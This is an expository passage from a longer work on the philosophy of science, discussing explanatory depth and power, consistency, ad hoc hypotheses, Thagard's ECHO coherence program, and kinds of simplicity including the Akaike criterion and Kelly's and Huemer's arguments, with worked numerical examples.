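Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the planet and r is the distance from its centre. At the Earth's surface r is about 6,371 km. At a height of 400 km, roughly that of the International Space Station, r is 6,771 km, and the acceleration is smaller by the square of the ratio:

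9.81 × (6,371 / 6,771)² ≈ 8.7 m/s²

Without air, an object dropped from a tower of that height would land after about 286 seconds by Galileo's law and about 300 seconds by Newton's. The table gives the acceleration in m/s² for several what-if questions.

| What if the object fell... | Galileo's constant | Newton's formula |
|---|---|---|
| near the Earth's surface? | 9.81 | 9.81 |
| 10 km up? | 9.81 | 9.78 |
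| 400 km up? | 9.81 | 8.7 |
| on Mars? | 9.81 | 3.7 |
| on an Earth with twice the mass and the same radius? | 9.81 | 19.6 |

Galileo's law goes wrong in the lower rows because it contains neither the planet's mass nor the distance from its centre. We could remove the exceptions by restricting the law to the area near the surface of a body with the Earth's mass and radius, but, as Hitchcock and Woodward observe, we still couldn't use it to work out what happens when the mass or radius changes. Newton turned these background conditions into variables. Hitchcock and Woodward think this is perhaps the most fundamental way to deepen an explanation, and it allows Newton's theory to explain Galileo's law by showing what the figure of 9.81 depends on.

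Biologists have done the same with the Hardy-Weinberg law, which predicts how common each genetic type will be in one generation from the gene frequencies in the previous one. The law holds only if, among other things, there is no migration, mutation or difference in reproductive fitness. Population geneticists have written more complex equations that include these factors as variables.

*Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* applies the same account to explanations of machine-learning models. It rates a generalization about a model's behaviour more highly if its variables are more abstract, its scope is broader or it is more accurate. Zukerman also keeps the what-if part of depth for such explanations but drops the causal part.

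"Depth" can also mean how far back an explanation traces the causes. David Lewis held that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. For the plant, one could go back from the water to the weather that supplied it, or fill in the steps between watering and growth. Hitchcock and Woodward agree that adding such information improves an explanation, but they object that a bare causal claim answers only one what-if question about each link. If we know only that the 20-metre drop caused the stone to take 2.02 seconds, we can infer that without that drop the fall would not have taken that time. With Galileo's law, we can work out the time for any moderate height.

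Keas treats the two kinds of depth as varieties of one virtue, with causal history applying to events and the range of what-if questions applying to laws. An explanation can have one kind without the other. The man with the missing beer might trace its disappearance to his wife's thirst, her thirst to a salty lunch and the lunch to a new cook, without knowing how much she would have drunk on a cooler day. Newton's formula can be used to answer many what-if questions about a falling stone, but it does not explain how the Earth came to have its mass. Anyone who claims that one theory is deeper than another should therefore say which kind of depth they mean.

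Depth can also conflict with accuracy. Hitchcock and Woodward give the example of old-fashioned institutional economics, which often describes particular markets correctly but explains little, whereas modern theories of industrial organization explain more but fit particular firms less well. Hitchcock and Woodward also cite Nancy Cartwright's argument that the same happens in physics. Physicists have to idealize and approximate to derive a particular system's behaviour from a fundamental law, and the result is often less accurate than a law based directly on measurements, such as one giving the decay rate of an unstable isotope.

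Weslake's *Explanatory Depth* (2010) defends a different account, on which explanations from other sciences can be deeper than those from fundamental physics. Hitchcock and Woodward's account seems to favour physics, because fundamental laws hold under the widest range of changes. But few economists would think they understood a rise in the price of bread better if they knew the position of every particle in the bakery. Such a description might answer more what-if questions, but almost all of them would be irrelevant to someone studying bread prices. Judging an explanation's depth therefore requires deciding which questions matter, as well as counting them.

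It is also doubtful whether depth is evidence for a theory, even though it is classed as an evidential virtue. In Hitchcock and Woodward's sense, a deep generalization has to answer its what-if questions correctly, so nobody can establish that a theory is deep without checking a good number of its answers. Before that, we know only that it offers many answers, and a false theory can do the same. In *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, Woodward (2024) takes a similar view of explanatory merit in general. He describes finding explanations as a goal of science in its own right and holds that, with one exception, the promise of a good explanation guides the search for hypotheses without showing which of them is true. Depth does help indirectly, because a theory that answers more what-if questions gives scientists more predictions to check.

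### Five components of explanatory power

Ylikoski and Kuorikoski also start from the idea that explanations answer what-if questions. In 2010 they divided explanatory power into five components, each of which helps people answer more of these questions or answer them more easily. The right-hand column gives the virtue that Keas considers closest to each component.

| Component | Meaning | Closest virtue in Keas's scheme |
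|---|---|---|
| Non-sensitivity | how far the explanatory factors can vary before the explanation fails | explanatory depth |
| Precision | how sharply the explanandum is distinguished from its alternatives | explanatory depth, with some accuracy |
| Factual accuracy | how truthfully the explanation describes what it cites | explanatory depth, with some accuracy |
| Degree of integration | how well the explanation connects with other theories | universal coherence |
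| Cognitive salience | how easily people can follow the explanation and see what it implies | internal coherence |

Knowles and Saatsi (2019), in *Mathematics and Explanatory Generality*, illustrate some of these with the tides. Newton's explanation is non-sensitive, since it would still work if the Sun and Moon had somewhat different masses or positions. It became better integrated when William Thomson connected it with Fourier analysis, a general method for breaking a complicated cycle into simple ones. The connection let scientists answer new what-if questions about local tides. Precision concerns the question more than the answer. Lisciandra (2025), in *Explanatory norms and interdisciplinary research*, says that the more precise the explanandum, the more what-if questions its explanation answers. Explaining why a stone took 2.02 seconds to fall, and not 2.10, is harder than explaining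 why it took less than a minute.

Three of these components fall under Keas's evidential virtues and two under his coherential ones. Cognitive salience matches internal coherence poorly, because a theory with no ad hoc additions can be very hard to follow, as general relativity is for most people. Ease of use seems closer to simplicity, which Keas classes as aesthetic. Ylikoski and Kuorikoski try to reduce simplicity and beauty to non-aesthetic virtues, but Keas rejects this because he thinks simplicity, beauty and unification are too closely connected to be separated.

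Saatsi (2022), in *Explanatory Power*, instead distinguishes the amount of true explanatory information in an explanation, which does not depend on us, from its capacity to give us understanding, which does. He puts integration and cognitive salience on the side that depends on us. On this view, a false simplification can improve an explanation by making the remaining true information easier to use. For a stone that falls 20 metres, Galileo's constant gives a time within about five millionths of a second of Newton's, and the calculation is much easier. Newton's formula is still better in non-sensitivity and very slightly more accurate, so which explanation has more power overall depends on how we weight the components.

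Disciplines tend to weight these components differently. Lisciandra proposes describing each field by the components it emphasizes and neglects, and argues that researchers from fields with similar profiles will find it easier to work together. She cites Melinda Fagan's study of a failed collaboration between theoretical biologists and experimenters in systems biology. Fagan traced their disagreement to different views of what an explanation should be.

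## Coherential virtues: consistency and fit with other beliefs

A theory can explain a great deal and still contradict itself, include a claim unconnected to the rest, or conflict with something we have good reason to believe. It can have one of these faults without the others. "All bread nourishes" and "Venus goes round the Sun" are consistent with each other, but they are too unrelated to form a theory. The parts of Copernicus's system fit together unusually well, but the system conflicted with the physics of its day.

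### Contradictions inside a theory

In ordinary logic, any claim follows from a contradiction. Suppose a theory implies both that Venus goes round the Sun and that it does not. If Venus goes round the Sun, then either Venus goes round the Sun or the Moon is made of cheese. But Venus does not go round the Sun, so the Moon is made of cheese. The same argument works for any other claim, so a self-contradictory theory rules out nothing. Heather Douglas therefore treats internal consistency as a minimum requirement, the only such requirement in her classification that concerns a theory apart from its evidence.

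Philosophers have nevertheless argued that scientists often succeed with inconsistent theories. Vickers (2013) examined eight supposed cases in *Understanding Inconsistent Science*. According to Keas's summary of Vickers's standard, scientists must use the propositions together and believe them to be true, not just approximate or idealized, and the propositions must imply a contradiction. Few of the eight cases meet all three conditions.

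The early calculus looks like the clearest example. To find the slope of the curve y = x², Newton and Leibniz in effect increased x by a tiny amount o and worked out how steeply the curve rises over that interval:

((x + o)² − x²) / o = 2x + o

They then dropped the o, which leaves 2x, the correct answer. But, as Bishop Berkeley complained in 1734, dividing by o makes sense only if o is not zero, and dropping it makes sense only if o is zero. Bangu (2014), in a review also titled *Understanding Inconsistent Science*, explains that Vickers separates the procedure from its justification. The procedure is a list of instructions that always gave a single, correct answer. Neither Newton nor Leibniz believed the contradictory claims. Newton had a justification close to the modern theory of limits, which he left unpublished for many years, and Leibniz regarded infinitely small quantities as useful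 fictions.

Bohr's theory of the atom (1913) fails the test for another reason. It assumes that orbiting electrons do not radiate, but classical electrodynamics, the established theory of charges and their fields, implies that they do. Muller (2014), in *The slaying of the iMongers*, points out that this contradiction is between the two theories, and that Bohr had given up the classical claim for atoms.

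Reviewers disagree about how many of Vickers's examples are real inconsistencies. Brown, in the essay review *Peter Vickers*, reads him as finding none, while Bangu counts two. One is a contradiction that Wolfgang Pauli derived from the quantum theory of the 1920s. The other arises in Newtonian cosmology. If matter fills infinite space evenly, the total gravitational pull on a body depends on how one adds up the contributions. According to Muller, nobody pointed this out until 1895, more than two centuries after Newton published his theory, because nobody had asked what that force would be.

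Consistency is harder to judge when a theory uses idealizations. A moving charge produces a field that acts back on the charge itself. Mathias Frisch derived a contradiction in classical electrodynamics by setting this self-force to zero, although the theory's basic equations imply that it is not zero. Muller replies that physicists who write "equals zero" here mean "too small to matter", which is compatible with the force not being zero. Frisch objects more broadly, in a 2016 review quoted by Keas, that we sometimes do not know whether a consistent theory underlies the idealization.

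Models of ocean waves often assume an infinitely deep ocean. Pincock, in *How to avoid inconsistent idealizations*, argues that people who use such models need not hold inconsistent beliefs. We can calculate that once the water is deeper than half a wavelength, the assumption changes the wave's speed by less than 0.2 per cent. A modeller can therefore write "infinitely deep" and believe only that the ocean is deep enough for the error to be small. Frisch's objection applies where nobody can calculate the error. Vickers's standard seems too lenient in those cases, because it excuses the contradiction as soon as scientists stop short of calling their assumptions true. However, Frisch (2014), in *Models and scientific representations or who is afraid of inconsistency?*, argues that people can still build and use models with inconsistent assumptions.

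### Ad hoc additions

In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium thought to carry light waves. They found no sign of it. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz suggested that bodies moving through the ether shrink in the direction of motion by just enough to hide the effect. At the Earth's orbital speed, about 30 km/s, the planet would be about 6 cm shorter. Einstein called the hypothesis ad hoc, and Lorentz admitted that inventing special hypotheses for each new result was somewhat artificial. Philosophers have since used the case to test definitions of "ad hoc".

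Karl Popper held that ad hoc hypotheses cannot be tested independently of the problem they were meant to solve. But Adolf Grünbaum showed, and Popper conceded, that the contraction hypothesis did make a separate prediction, which an experiment by Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike proved false.

Many philosophers call a hypothesis ad hoc if its only support is the evidence that prompted it. Schindler, in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, argues that this definition misclassifies some hypotheses. Before anyone saw Neptune, the only evidence for it was the orbit of Uranus, yet astronomers did not regard the planet as ad hoc. Schindler also argues that independent evidence does not always stop a hypothesis from being ad hoc. Physicists had criticized the Higgs mechanism, which accounts for the masses of elementary particles, partly because they had to take many of those masses from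 experiments instead of deriving them from the theory. In 2012 they found the particle that the mechanism predicts. Simon Friederich and colleagues concluded that the mechanism was no longer ad hoc, but Schindler replies that the discovery did not change its arbitrary features.

Smid's *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions* (2022) gives a less technical counterexample. A parapsychologist claims that sceptical observers disturb psychic phenomena. Every failed demonstration in front of a sceptic fits this claim, so it has plenty of further support, yet it is still ad hoc.

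For Schindler, the fault in an ad hoc hypothesis is poor integration. A hypothesis introduced to save a theory is ad hoc if the data support it but neither the theory nor accepted background theories give a good reason to believe it. For example, Venus never appears more than about 47° from the Sun. To account for this, Ptolemy had to stipulate that the centre of the planet's epicycle always lies on the line from the Earth to the Sun, though nothing else in his theory required it. In Copernicus's system, the limit follows from the arrangement of the orbits. Venus's orbit is about 0.72 times the size of the Earth's, so the widest possible angle has a sine of 0.72, which makes it about 46° (it varies slightly because the orbits are not exact circles).

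This account also explains why the Neptune hypothesis was not ad hoc, since Newton's laws implied that something was pulling Uranus off course. The Vulcan hypothesis was wrong, but by the same reasoning it was not ad hoc. But another of Schindler's verdicts is hard to reconcile with his definition. If the Earth goes round the Sun, the stars should appear to shift slightly during the year. Nobody could see this shift until the nineteenth century, and Copernicus accounted for its absence by supposing that the stars were much farther away than astronomers had thought. Schindler calls this hypothesis ad hoc because it conflicted with the background theories of the time. Yet Copernicus's theory and the missing shift together imply that the stars are very distant, much as Newton's theory and the path of Uranus implied an unseen mass. *Moving Too Fast* proposes that a hypothesis is ad hoc only if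 the core of the theory, its auxiliary assumptions and the evidence do not together entail it. By that definition, Copernicus's hypothesis is not ad hoc. It seems clearer to say that it fitted badly with other beliefs.

Smid calls a solution to a problem ad hoc if it does not diagnose the problem, or if no good explanation backs it, provided that it is reasonable to demand these things. For example, at least five people in the French village of Pont-Saint-Esprit died after eating bread in August 1951, so anyone who believes that all bread nourishes has to allow an exception. It is true that all bread nourishes except the bread in Pont-Saint-Esprit that August, but this does not show what went wrong. A better solution is to exclude all bread that contains a poison, and to add that ergot is a poison and that this bread contained it. This identifies the problem and explains it. The definition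 also covers solutions in philosophy and mathematics, where experiments can seldom decide.

Schindler and Smid would agree about most cases, because a good explanation of why a hypothesis holds is usually also a reason to believe it. Lorentz seems to have reasoned similarly. In 1915 he told Einstein that the contraction would have looked less ad hoc if he had stressed his argument that motion through the ether affects the forces between molecules as it affects electrical forces. Schindler thinks the argument was too weak to succeed, but Lorentz was offering a theoretical reason rather than a new prediction.

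Hunt (2012) concludes in *On Ad Hoc Hypotheses* that scientists call hypotheses ad hoc according to their individual aesthetic sense, and that the term is meaningless if later data can make a hypothesis stop being ad hoc. Schindler replies that scientists who disagree about whether a hypothesis is ad hoc may be mistaken, and that if the term meant nothing, no one could object to patching a failing theory at will. Keas adds that new discoveries can settle a dispute about ad hocness without showing that the dispute was subjective.

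These replies seem right about Hunt's second point, since we also withdraw accusations against people when new evidence turns up. The first point is stronger. Smid requires that a demand for explanation be reasonable, and Schindler allows that scientists may weigh the connections between a hypothesis and a theory differently, so both leave room for judgement. Still, judging how strong a connection is is not merely expressing a taste. An ad hoc addition usually also makes a theory less simple, but a theory can gain an extra assumption without becoming ad hoc if the rest of the theory supports it.

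### Agreement with other beliefs

Keas uses steady-state cosmology, the main rival of the Big Bang theory in the middle of the twentieth century, as his example of poor fit with other warranted beliefs. Defenders of the steady-state theory held that the universe has always had the same average density. Because the universe is expanding, new matter would have to appear continually to keep the density constant. This conflicted with the principle that the total amount of matter and energy never changes.

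The steady-state theory contradicted the conservation law as physicists stated it, but none of the measurements on which they based the law. It required roughly one new hydrogen atom per cubic metre every billion years, which no laboratory could have noticed. Astronomers gave up the theory mainly because of new observations, above all the faint microwave radiation that Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson discovered in 1965. Unlike the Big Bang theory, the steady-state theory did not explain this radiation.

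Conflict with accepted beliefs cannot generally be decisive against a theory. A new theory that succeeds where the accepted one fails has to contradict it somewhere, as Muller observes about Bohr. Helen Longino, who counts novelty as a virtue, worries that requiring agreement protects established views and discourages new ideas. Partly for her reasons, Keas avoids the word "conservatism" for this virtue. His version concerns fit only with warranted beliefs, whereas Quine and Ullian's conservatism favours beliefs because we already hold them. Correcting a belief that a community has long held without evidence goes against conservatism but need not conflict with anything warranted.

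That distinction does not fully answer Longino, since people usually think their beliefs are warranted. Even warranted beliefs are sometimes false, as with the wave theory of light in 1905. A more useful rule is to weigh a conflict with an existing belief by the strength of the evidence for that belief. Conservatism beyond that point saves people the work of revising what they know, but it is hard to see why it would make a theory more likely to be true.

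Analogy raises a similar question. Darwin compared natural selection with the work of breeders, who change pigeons and cattle by choosing which animals reproduce. The comparison supported his theory because it showed that selection can change a species. Other analogies have misled scientists. Sound waves need a medium such as air, so physicists expected light waves to need one too, which was one reason they believed in the ether that Lorentz tried to save. An analogy supports a hypothesis only to the extent that the two cases share the features that produce the effect, and scientists may not know whether they do until they have tested the hypothesis in other ways.

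### Thagard's program ECHO

Thagard (1989), in *Explanatory coherence*, tried to turn judgements of coherence into a calculation. Under his theory's seven principles, a hypothesis coheres with what it explains, with what explains it, with other hypotheses that help it explain something, and with hypotheses that offer analogous explanations. Contradictory propositions are incoherent with each other. Reports of observations have some acceptability of their own. We should accept a hypothesis if it coheres better overall than its competitors.

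His program, ECHO, represents each proposition by a unit in a network, and each unit has an activation between −1 and 1. If two propositions cohere, an excitatory link between their units tends to move their activations in the same direction. If they contradict each other, an inhibitory link tends to move their activations apart. Observations get extra support from a special unit whose activation stays at 1. The program updates all the other units together, repeatedly, until their activations stop changing. It then accepts the propositions whose units have activations above zero.

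Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, give a rule for the updating. For each unit, multiply the activation of every linked unit by the strength of the link and add up the results to get the net input. Then:

- if the net input is positive: new activation = 0.95 × old activation + net input × (1 − old activation)
- if it is negative: new activation = 0.95 × old activation + net input × (old activation + 1)

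The factor 0.95 makes an activation fade if nothing sustains it. The last bracket keeps it between −1 and 1.

The phases of Venus are a small example. The hypothesis that Venus goes round the Sun explains why it sometimes looks full and sometimes looks like a crescent. The rival hypothesis from Ptolemy's system, that Venus stays between the Earth and the Sun, explains only the crescent. Suppose, for illustration, that each explanation is a link of strength 0.04, the contradiction between the hypotheses is a link of −0.06, and the extra support for each observation is a link of 0.05. Every unit starts at 0.01.

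In the first cycle, the net input to "Venus goes round the Sun" is 0.04 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.01 − 0.06 × 0.01 = 0.0002. Its new activation is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.0002 × 0.99, or about 0.0097. The activations of the observations rise to about 0.06 because of their extra support.

| Proposition | Start | After 1 cycle | After 10 | After 20 | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venus sometimes looks full | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
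| Venus sometimes looks like a crescent | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Venus goes round the Sun | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Venus stays between the Earth and the Sun | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 | −0.15 |

Ptolemy's hypothesis gains activation for about twenty cycles because it explains the crescent. It then loses activation as its rival becomes strong enough to suppress it, and ECHO rejects it. The final activations are not probabilities, and *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence* contrasts ECHO's reasoning with methods that do calculate probabilities.

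Thagard and Verbeurgt also describe the task without a network, as choosing which propositions to accept and which to reject. A choice satisfies an excitatory link if it accepts both propositions or rejects both, and an inhibitory link if it accepts one and rejects the other. The most coherent choice satisfies links with the greatest total strength. Here that is ECHO's choice, with a total of 0.24. Without the extra support for observations, ECHO's choice ties with three others at 0.14. One of them accepts only Ptolemy's hypothesis and rejects both observations.

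An old objection to coherence as a guide to truth is that a set of beliefs can fit together perfectly and have nothing to do with the world. Thagard and Verbeurgt answer that their method gives priority to observations, which the world partly causes. The Venus example supports them, but it also shows that the connection with the world comes from that priority, since coherence alone would not give the astronomer a reason to believe the telescope.

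Finding the best set of propositions to accept is easy when there are only four, but 100 propositions can be accepted or rejected in more than 10³⁰ ways. Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. ECHO only approximates the best answer, but it has settled in fewer than 200 cycles even with more than 150 propositions. Thagard applied it to Lavoisier's case for oxygen against the older phlogiston theory of burning and to Darwin's case against creationism.

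The program has two serious limits. Its users have to enter what explains what, so it cannot settle a dispute about whether a hypothesis explains anything, and its links join propositions only in pairs. Schoch (2000), in *A fuzzy measure for explanatory coherence*, objects that such links cannot properly represent an explanation that involves more than two propositions, and Thagard and Verbeurgt concede that the method cannot handle three propositions that are inconsistent only together. Duhem's problem has this form. Newton's laws, the belief that there were only seven planets and the observed path of Uranus could not all be correct, although any two of them could.

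### Is coherence a separate virtue?

Adolfas Mackonis argues that coherence should not be listed as an explanatory virtue, although authors cite it more often than any other. On his view, coherence is the same thing as explanatory power, the overall quality that an explanation gets from its unification, depth and simplicity. Using coherence as one criterion of that quality would therefore be circular.

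ECHO supports his point for one sense of the word. The excitatory links in the Venus example exist because one proposition explains another, and the settled activations already reflect how much each hypothesis explains. Someone who compared the hypotheses by explanatory breadth and then added points for their ECHO scores would count the same merit twice. The problem is more double counting than vicious circularity, because ECHO's users judge only whether a hypothesis explains an observation, and the program computes from those judgments which hypothesis explains the observations best.

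The argument does not apply to the other senses of coherence. A theory can be logically consistent and explain nothing. Unification, depth and simplicity also don't guarantee agreement with other beliefs, since a theory could have all three and still conflict with a well-tested law. Mackonis could reply that the theory and the law together then make a less unified picture of the world. But that reply appeals to the unification of everything we believe rather than of a single theory, and a critic could fairly say that this broader unification is just coherence.

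Ad hocness falls between these cases. If Smid is right that an ad hoc solution is one that fails to explain, then not being ad hoc is part of what makes an explanation good, and Mackonis's account can include it. If Schindler is right, the theory can also support a hypothesis in ways other than explaining it, for example by ruling out the alternatives, so not being ad hoc is partly independent of explanation.

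*Virtuously Circular* (Freivogel 2023) also explains coherence through other virtues, but for reflective equilibrium, a method in which people adjust their general principles and particular judgements to each other until the two agree. Freivogel uses consistency along with virtues such as simplicity and broad scope to specify what agreement requires. Including consistency seems better than leaving it out, because no amount of simplicity or scope can make up for a contradiction.

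## Simplicity and beauty

One theory can be simpler than another even when both are free of contradictions, fit the same evidence and agree equally well with our other beliefs. Philosophers call the advice to prefer the simpler one Ockham's razor, after the fourteenth-century philosopher William of Ockham. Newton put a version of it first among his rules for studying nature. Francis Crick, one of the discoverers of the structure of DNA, thought it useful in physics but dangerous in biology. They may have meant different things by simplicity, because people call theories simple for several reasons.

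### Kinds of simplicity

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity*, philosophers often distinguish parsimony, which concerns the things a theory posits, from elegance, which concerns the number and conciseness of its principles. A parsimonious theory may posit fewer individual things or fewer kinds of thing. Statisticians usually measure simplicity by counting adjustable parameters, the numbers in a theory that its users set to match the data. Information theorists measure how briefly one can state a theory or use it to describe the data. Another kind of simplicity is claiming less than a rival theory, which Quine and Ullian called modesty.

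These measures can rank the same two theories differently. Leverrier tried to explain Mercury's orbit by proposing a planet, Vulcan. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that the orbit could also be explained if gravity weakened with the distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of exactly 2.

| Kind of simplicity | Newton's law with Vulcan | Hall's law without Vulcan | Simpler theory |
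|---|---|---|---|
| Individual things | one extra planet | no extra bodies | Hall's |
| Kinds of thing | planets, already accepted | the same | tie |
| Conciseness of principles | power of 2 | power of 2.00000016 | Newton's with Vulcan |
| Extra adjustable parameters | up to seven: a mass, and six numbers for an orbit | one: the power | Hall's |
| Length of description | a law, a mass and an orbit | a law with a longer number in it | Hall's |
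| Modesty | does not imply Hall's law | does not imply Vulcan | no ranking |

Hall's proposal was wrong too, because it gave the wrong motion for the Moon.

Scientists have disagreed about simplicity for the same reason. Galileo thought circular motion was simpler than elliptical motion and never adopted Kepler's ellipses. Kepler stressed that ellipses let him use far fewer orbits and reduce the planets' motions to three laws.

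Some of the counts also depend on how we describe the world. A circle has the equation x² + y² = a² in ordinary coordinates, but only r = a if we measure distance from its centre. Physicists could argue about whether a new particle made of familiar parts is a new kind of thing. Information theorists have a partial answer for length of description. They measure it by the shortest computer program that reproduces the data, and can prove that changing the programming language alters this length by no more than a fixed amount. Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, replies that the fixed amount can be as large as we like, so we can always reverse a ranking by choosing a different language.

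Simplicity overlaps with the absence of ad hoc hypotheses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* explains how a measure that Thagard proposed in 1988 captures this overlap. The measure subtracts the number of auxiliary assumptions a theory needs from the number of facts it explains, then divides the result by the number of facts. A theory that explains ten facts with two assumptions scores 8/10, or 0.8. Adding an assumption that explains only one more fact lowers the score to 8/11, about 0.73, while adding one that explains six more facts raises it to 13/16, about 0.81. One weakness of the measure is that it counts a trivial assumption as much as a huge one.

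On Schindler's account, Vulcan was not ad hoc, but Hall's law was, because nothing in the physics of the time gave a reason for the exponent 2.00000016. Counting entities would instead favor Hall's law, which posited fewer things.

### Modesty and probability

Modesty is the only kind of simplicity in the table that makes a hypothesis more probable by logic alone. Suppose the man with the missing beer thinks there is a 0.8 probability that his wife drank it, and a 0.1 probability that, if she did, she did it to annoy him. The probability that she drank it to annoy him is then 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. Whatever the numbers, the longer claim can never be more probable than the shorter one, because the shorter claim is true in every situation in which the longer one is.

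The other kinds of simplicity usually involve a choice between hypotheses that contradict each other, and logic does not help with that choice. Sober's article on Ockham's razor in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes between leaving out whatever an explanation does not need (the "razor of silence") and denying that it exists (the "razor of denial"). The man can safely say that his wife drank the beer and leave open whether she was thirsty. If he adds that she was not thirsty, he posits one thing fewer than someone who says she was, but he is probably wrong.

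Psychologists have used both the razor of silence and the razor of denial. B. F. Skinner was silent about inner mental states because he thought they were unnecessary for relating stimulus to response. C. Lloyd Morgan wanted psychologists to deny that an animal has a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough to explain its behaviour.

Modesty can favour the theory with more parameters. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed giving simpler laws higher prior probabilities, and he counted a circular orbit as simpler than an elliptical one because its equation has one fewer parameter. Karl Popper objected that a circle is a special case of an ellipse, so the claim that planets move in circles implies that they move in ellipses and cannot be more probable. Jeffreys's defenders can avoid the contradiction by comparing circles only with ellipses that are not circles. But then neither claim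 implies the other, and they need some other reason to give the circle the higher prior.

Modesty has an obvious cost as well. The safest hypothesis about the beer is that something happened to it, and that explains nothing.

Roche (2018), in *The Perils of Parsimony*, argues that a more parsimonious theory is not always more probable than an otherwise equal rival. He thinks this is a problem even for inference to the best explanation as philosophers usually understand it. The arguments for simplicity that have held up best each concern one kind of simplicity and need assumptions beyond the laws of probability.

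### Overfitting and the Akaike criterion

A curve with many adjustable parameters can overfit a noisy sample and then do badly on new points. A curve with too few parameters misses the real pattern. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to estimate how well a family of curves will predict new data, and in 1994 Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used his result to explain why simplicity matters in science. Statisticians usually write Akaike's criterion like this:

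AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, L is the likelihood of the data under the family's best-fitting curve, and ln is the natural logarithm. The family with the lowest score has the highest estimated accuracy on new data.

Suppose we fit a straight line and a cubic curve to the same points. The line has three parameters (its slope, its height and the size of the noise). The cubic has two more, which let it bend.

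| Family | k | ln L | 2k | −2 ln L | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 3 | −50 | 6 | 100 | 106 |
| Cubic | 5 | −48.9 | 10 | 97.8 | 107.8 |

The cubic fits better, making the data about three times as probable as the line does. But we should still use the line for predictions. Each extra parameter has to raise ln L by more than 1 to be worth including, and the cubic's two extra parameters raise it by only 1.1 in total.

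The penalty is needed because we fit the parameters to the same data we use to measure accuracy, which makes every family look more accurate than it is. Akaike proved that, under standard statistical assumptions, this inflates ln L by about one unit per parameter.

Simplicity matters less as data accumulate. If we had twice as many points with the same slight bend, both values of ln L would roughly double. The line would score 206 and the cubic 205.6, so we should switch to the cubic.

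Statisticians do not agree on the size of the penalty. The Bayesian information criterion, another common rule, replaces 2k with k ln n, where n is the number of data points. With 100 points, each parameter adds 4.6 to the score instead of 2. If the cubic had reached a ln L of −47, we would choose it by Akaike's criterion (104 against 106) but choose the line by the Bayesian one (113.8 against 117.0). Forster and Sober see no real conflict, because Akaike's criterion is for predicting accurately and the Bayesian one is for finding the family that is most probably true.

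Akaike's result covers only adjustable parameters, and it applies only when the data are noisy and the aim is to predict more data from the same source. The number of parameters is also an imperfect measure of flexibility. The curve y = a sin bx has just two, but a large enough b gives it as many wiggles as we like.

Kelly objects that none of this helps us find the true theory. Even if God told us the true theory, he argues, it might have so many parameters that a false but simpler one would give better predictions from limited data. If the truth lies in the smaller of two families and the larger has one extra parameter, Akaike's criterion selects the larger one about 16 per cent of the time, however large the sample. Forster and Sober accept that, in curve-fitting, simplicity is a guide to accurate prediction and not to truth.

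### The Bayesian penalty for flexible theories

Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, defends a different argument, which does concern truth. Suppose your lamp and your computer go off at the same moment. Either the power failed, or the bulb burned out and the computer crashed. If the power failed, they had to go off together. Two separate faults could have happened at any two times, so it would be a remarkable coincidence for them to happen at once. The evidence is therefore much more probable if there was one cause than two.

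The same holds for theories in general. Suppose a simple theory allows two equally probable observations, and a complex theory allows those two and two others, all four equally probable. If we then make an observation that both theories allow, its probability is ½ under the simple theory and ¼ under the complex one. If we thought the two theories equally probable beforehand, we should now think the simple one twice as probable as the complex one.

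Huemer extends the argument from parameters to entities. When Leverrier posited Neptune, he could adjust the planet's mass and orbit to fit the path of Uranus. With 83 new planets, he would have had 83 masses and orbits to adjust and could have fit a far greater range of paths.

To test whether likelihood is what matters, Huemer changes the lamp example. You leave for six months with the lamp and computer on, and when you return both are off. Power failures are short, so one could explain this only if it began within a few hours of your return. Six months is plenty of time for a bulb to burn out and a computer to crash. Two faults are now the better explanation, although one cause is still simpler. It also doesn't seem right to give the power failure extra credit for its simplicity. The example is good evidence that, at least in everyday cases, we care about simplicity because of its effect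 on likelihoods.

Kelly objects that the argument depends on how we distribute the priors. Suppose the complex theory could be true in four ways, only one of which fits the data. If we give the two theories equal priors, the simple theory gets ½ and each version of the complex one gets ⅛. Once the data rule out the other three versions, the simple theory is four times as probable as the remaining one. But if we instead give a prior of ⅕ to the simple theory and to each version of the complex one, the simple theory and the surviving version end up equally probable. This second distribution no longer puts each version of the complex theory at a disadvantage, but it disadvantages the simple theory by giving the complex one a total prior of ⅘.

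Kelly's objection is strongest when we know nothing about the parameters. For lamps and computers, we can find out how often the power fails and how long bulbs last, and use these rates to set our priors. We have no such rates for choosing between theories of fundamental physics, so the objection is hard to answer there.

Huemer limits the argument to cases where the more complex theory allows a wider range of observations. An extra entity that makes no new observations possible does not lower a theory's likelihood.

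### Kelly's argument from changes of mind

Kelly compares Ockham's razor to a broken thermometer. Anyone who follows it will choose the simple theory whether the truth is simple or complex, so the choice cannot indicate which it is. People who prefer simple theories will reach the truth eventually as data come in, but so will people with almost any other preference. Kelly says that defending the razor on this ground is like claiming that a flat tyre helps you get to work because you can fix it.

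Kelly argues instead that preferring simplicity leads to the truth with the fewest changes of mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with an example from Oliver Schulte, who worked on it with him. Physicists are looking for a particle that may not exist. One physicist denies that it exists until somebody detects it, so she will change her mind at most once. Another believes in the particle but plans to give up after ten thousand failed searches. If the particle turns up on the next search, he will have changed his mind twice. A limit of a million searches would not help, since the particle could turn up just after that.

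Kelly applies the same reasoning to theories with different numbers of parameters, where an effect may be too small to notice until the data improve. In both cases, new data can refute the simpler hypothesis but never conclusively establish it. The argument covers this kind of simplicity, whether it concerns things or effects.

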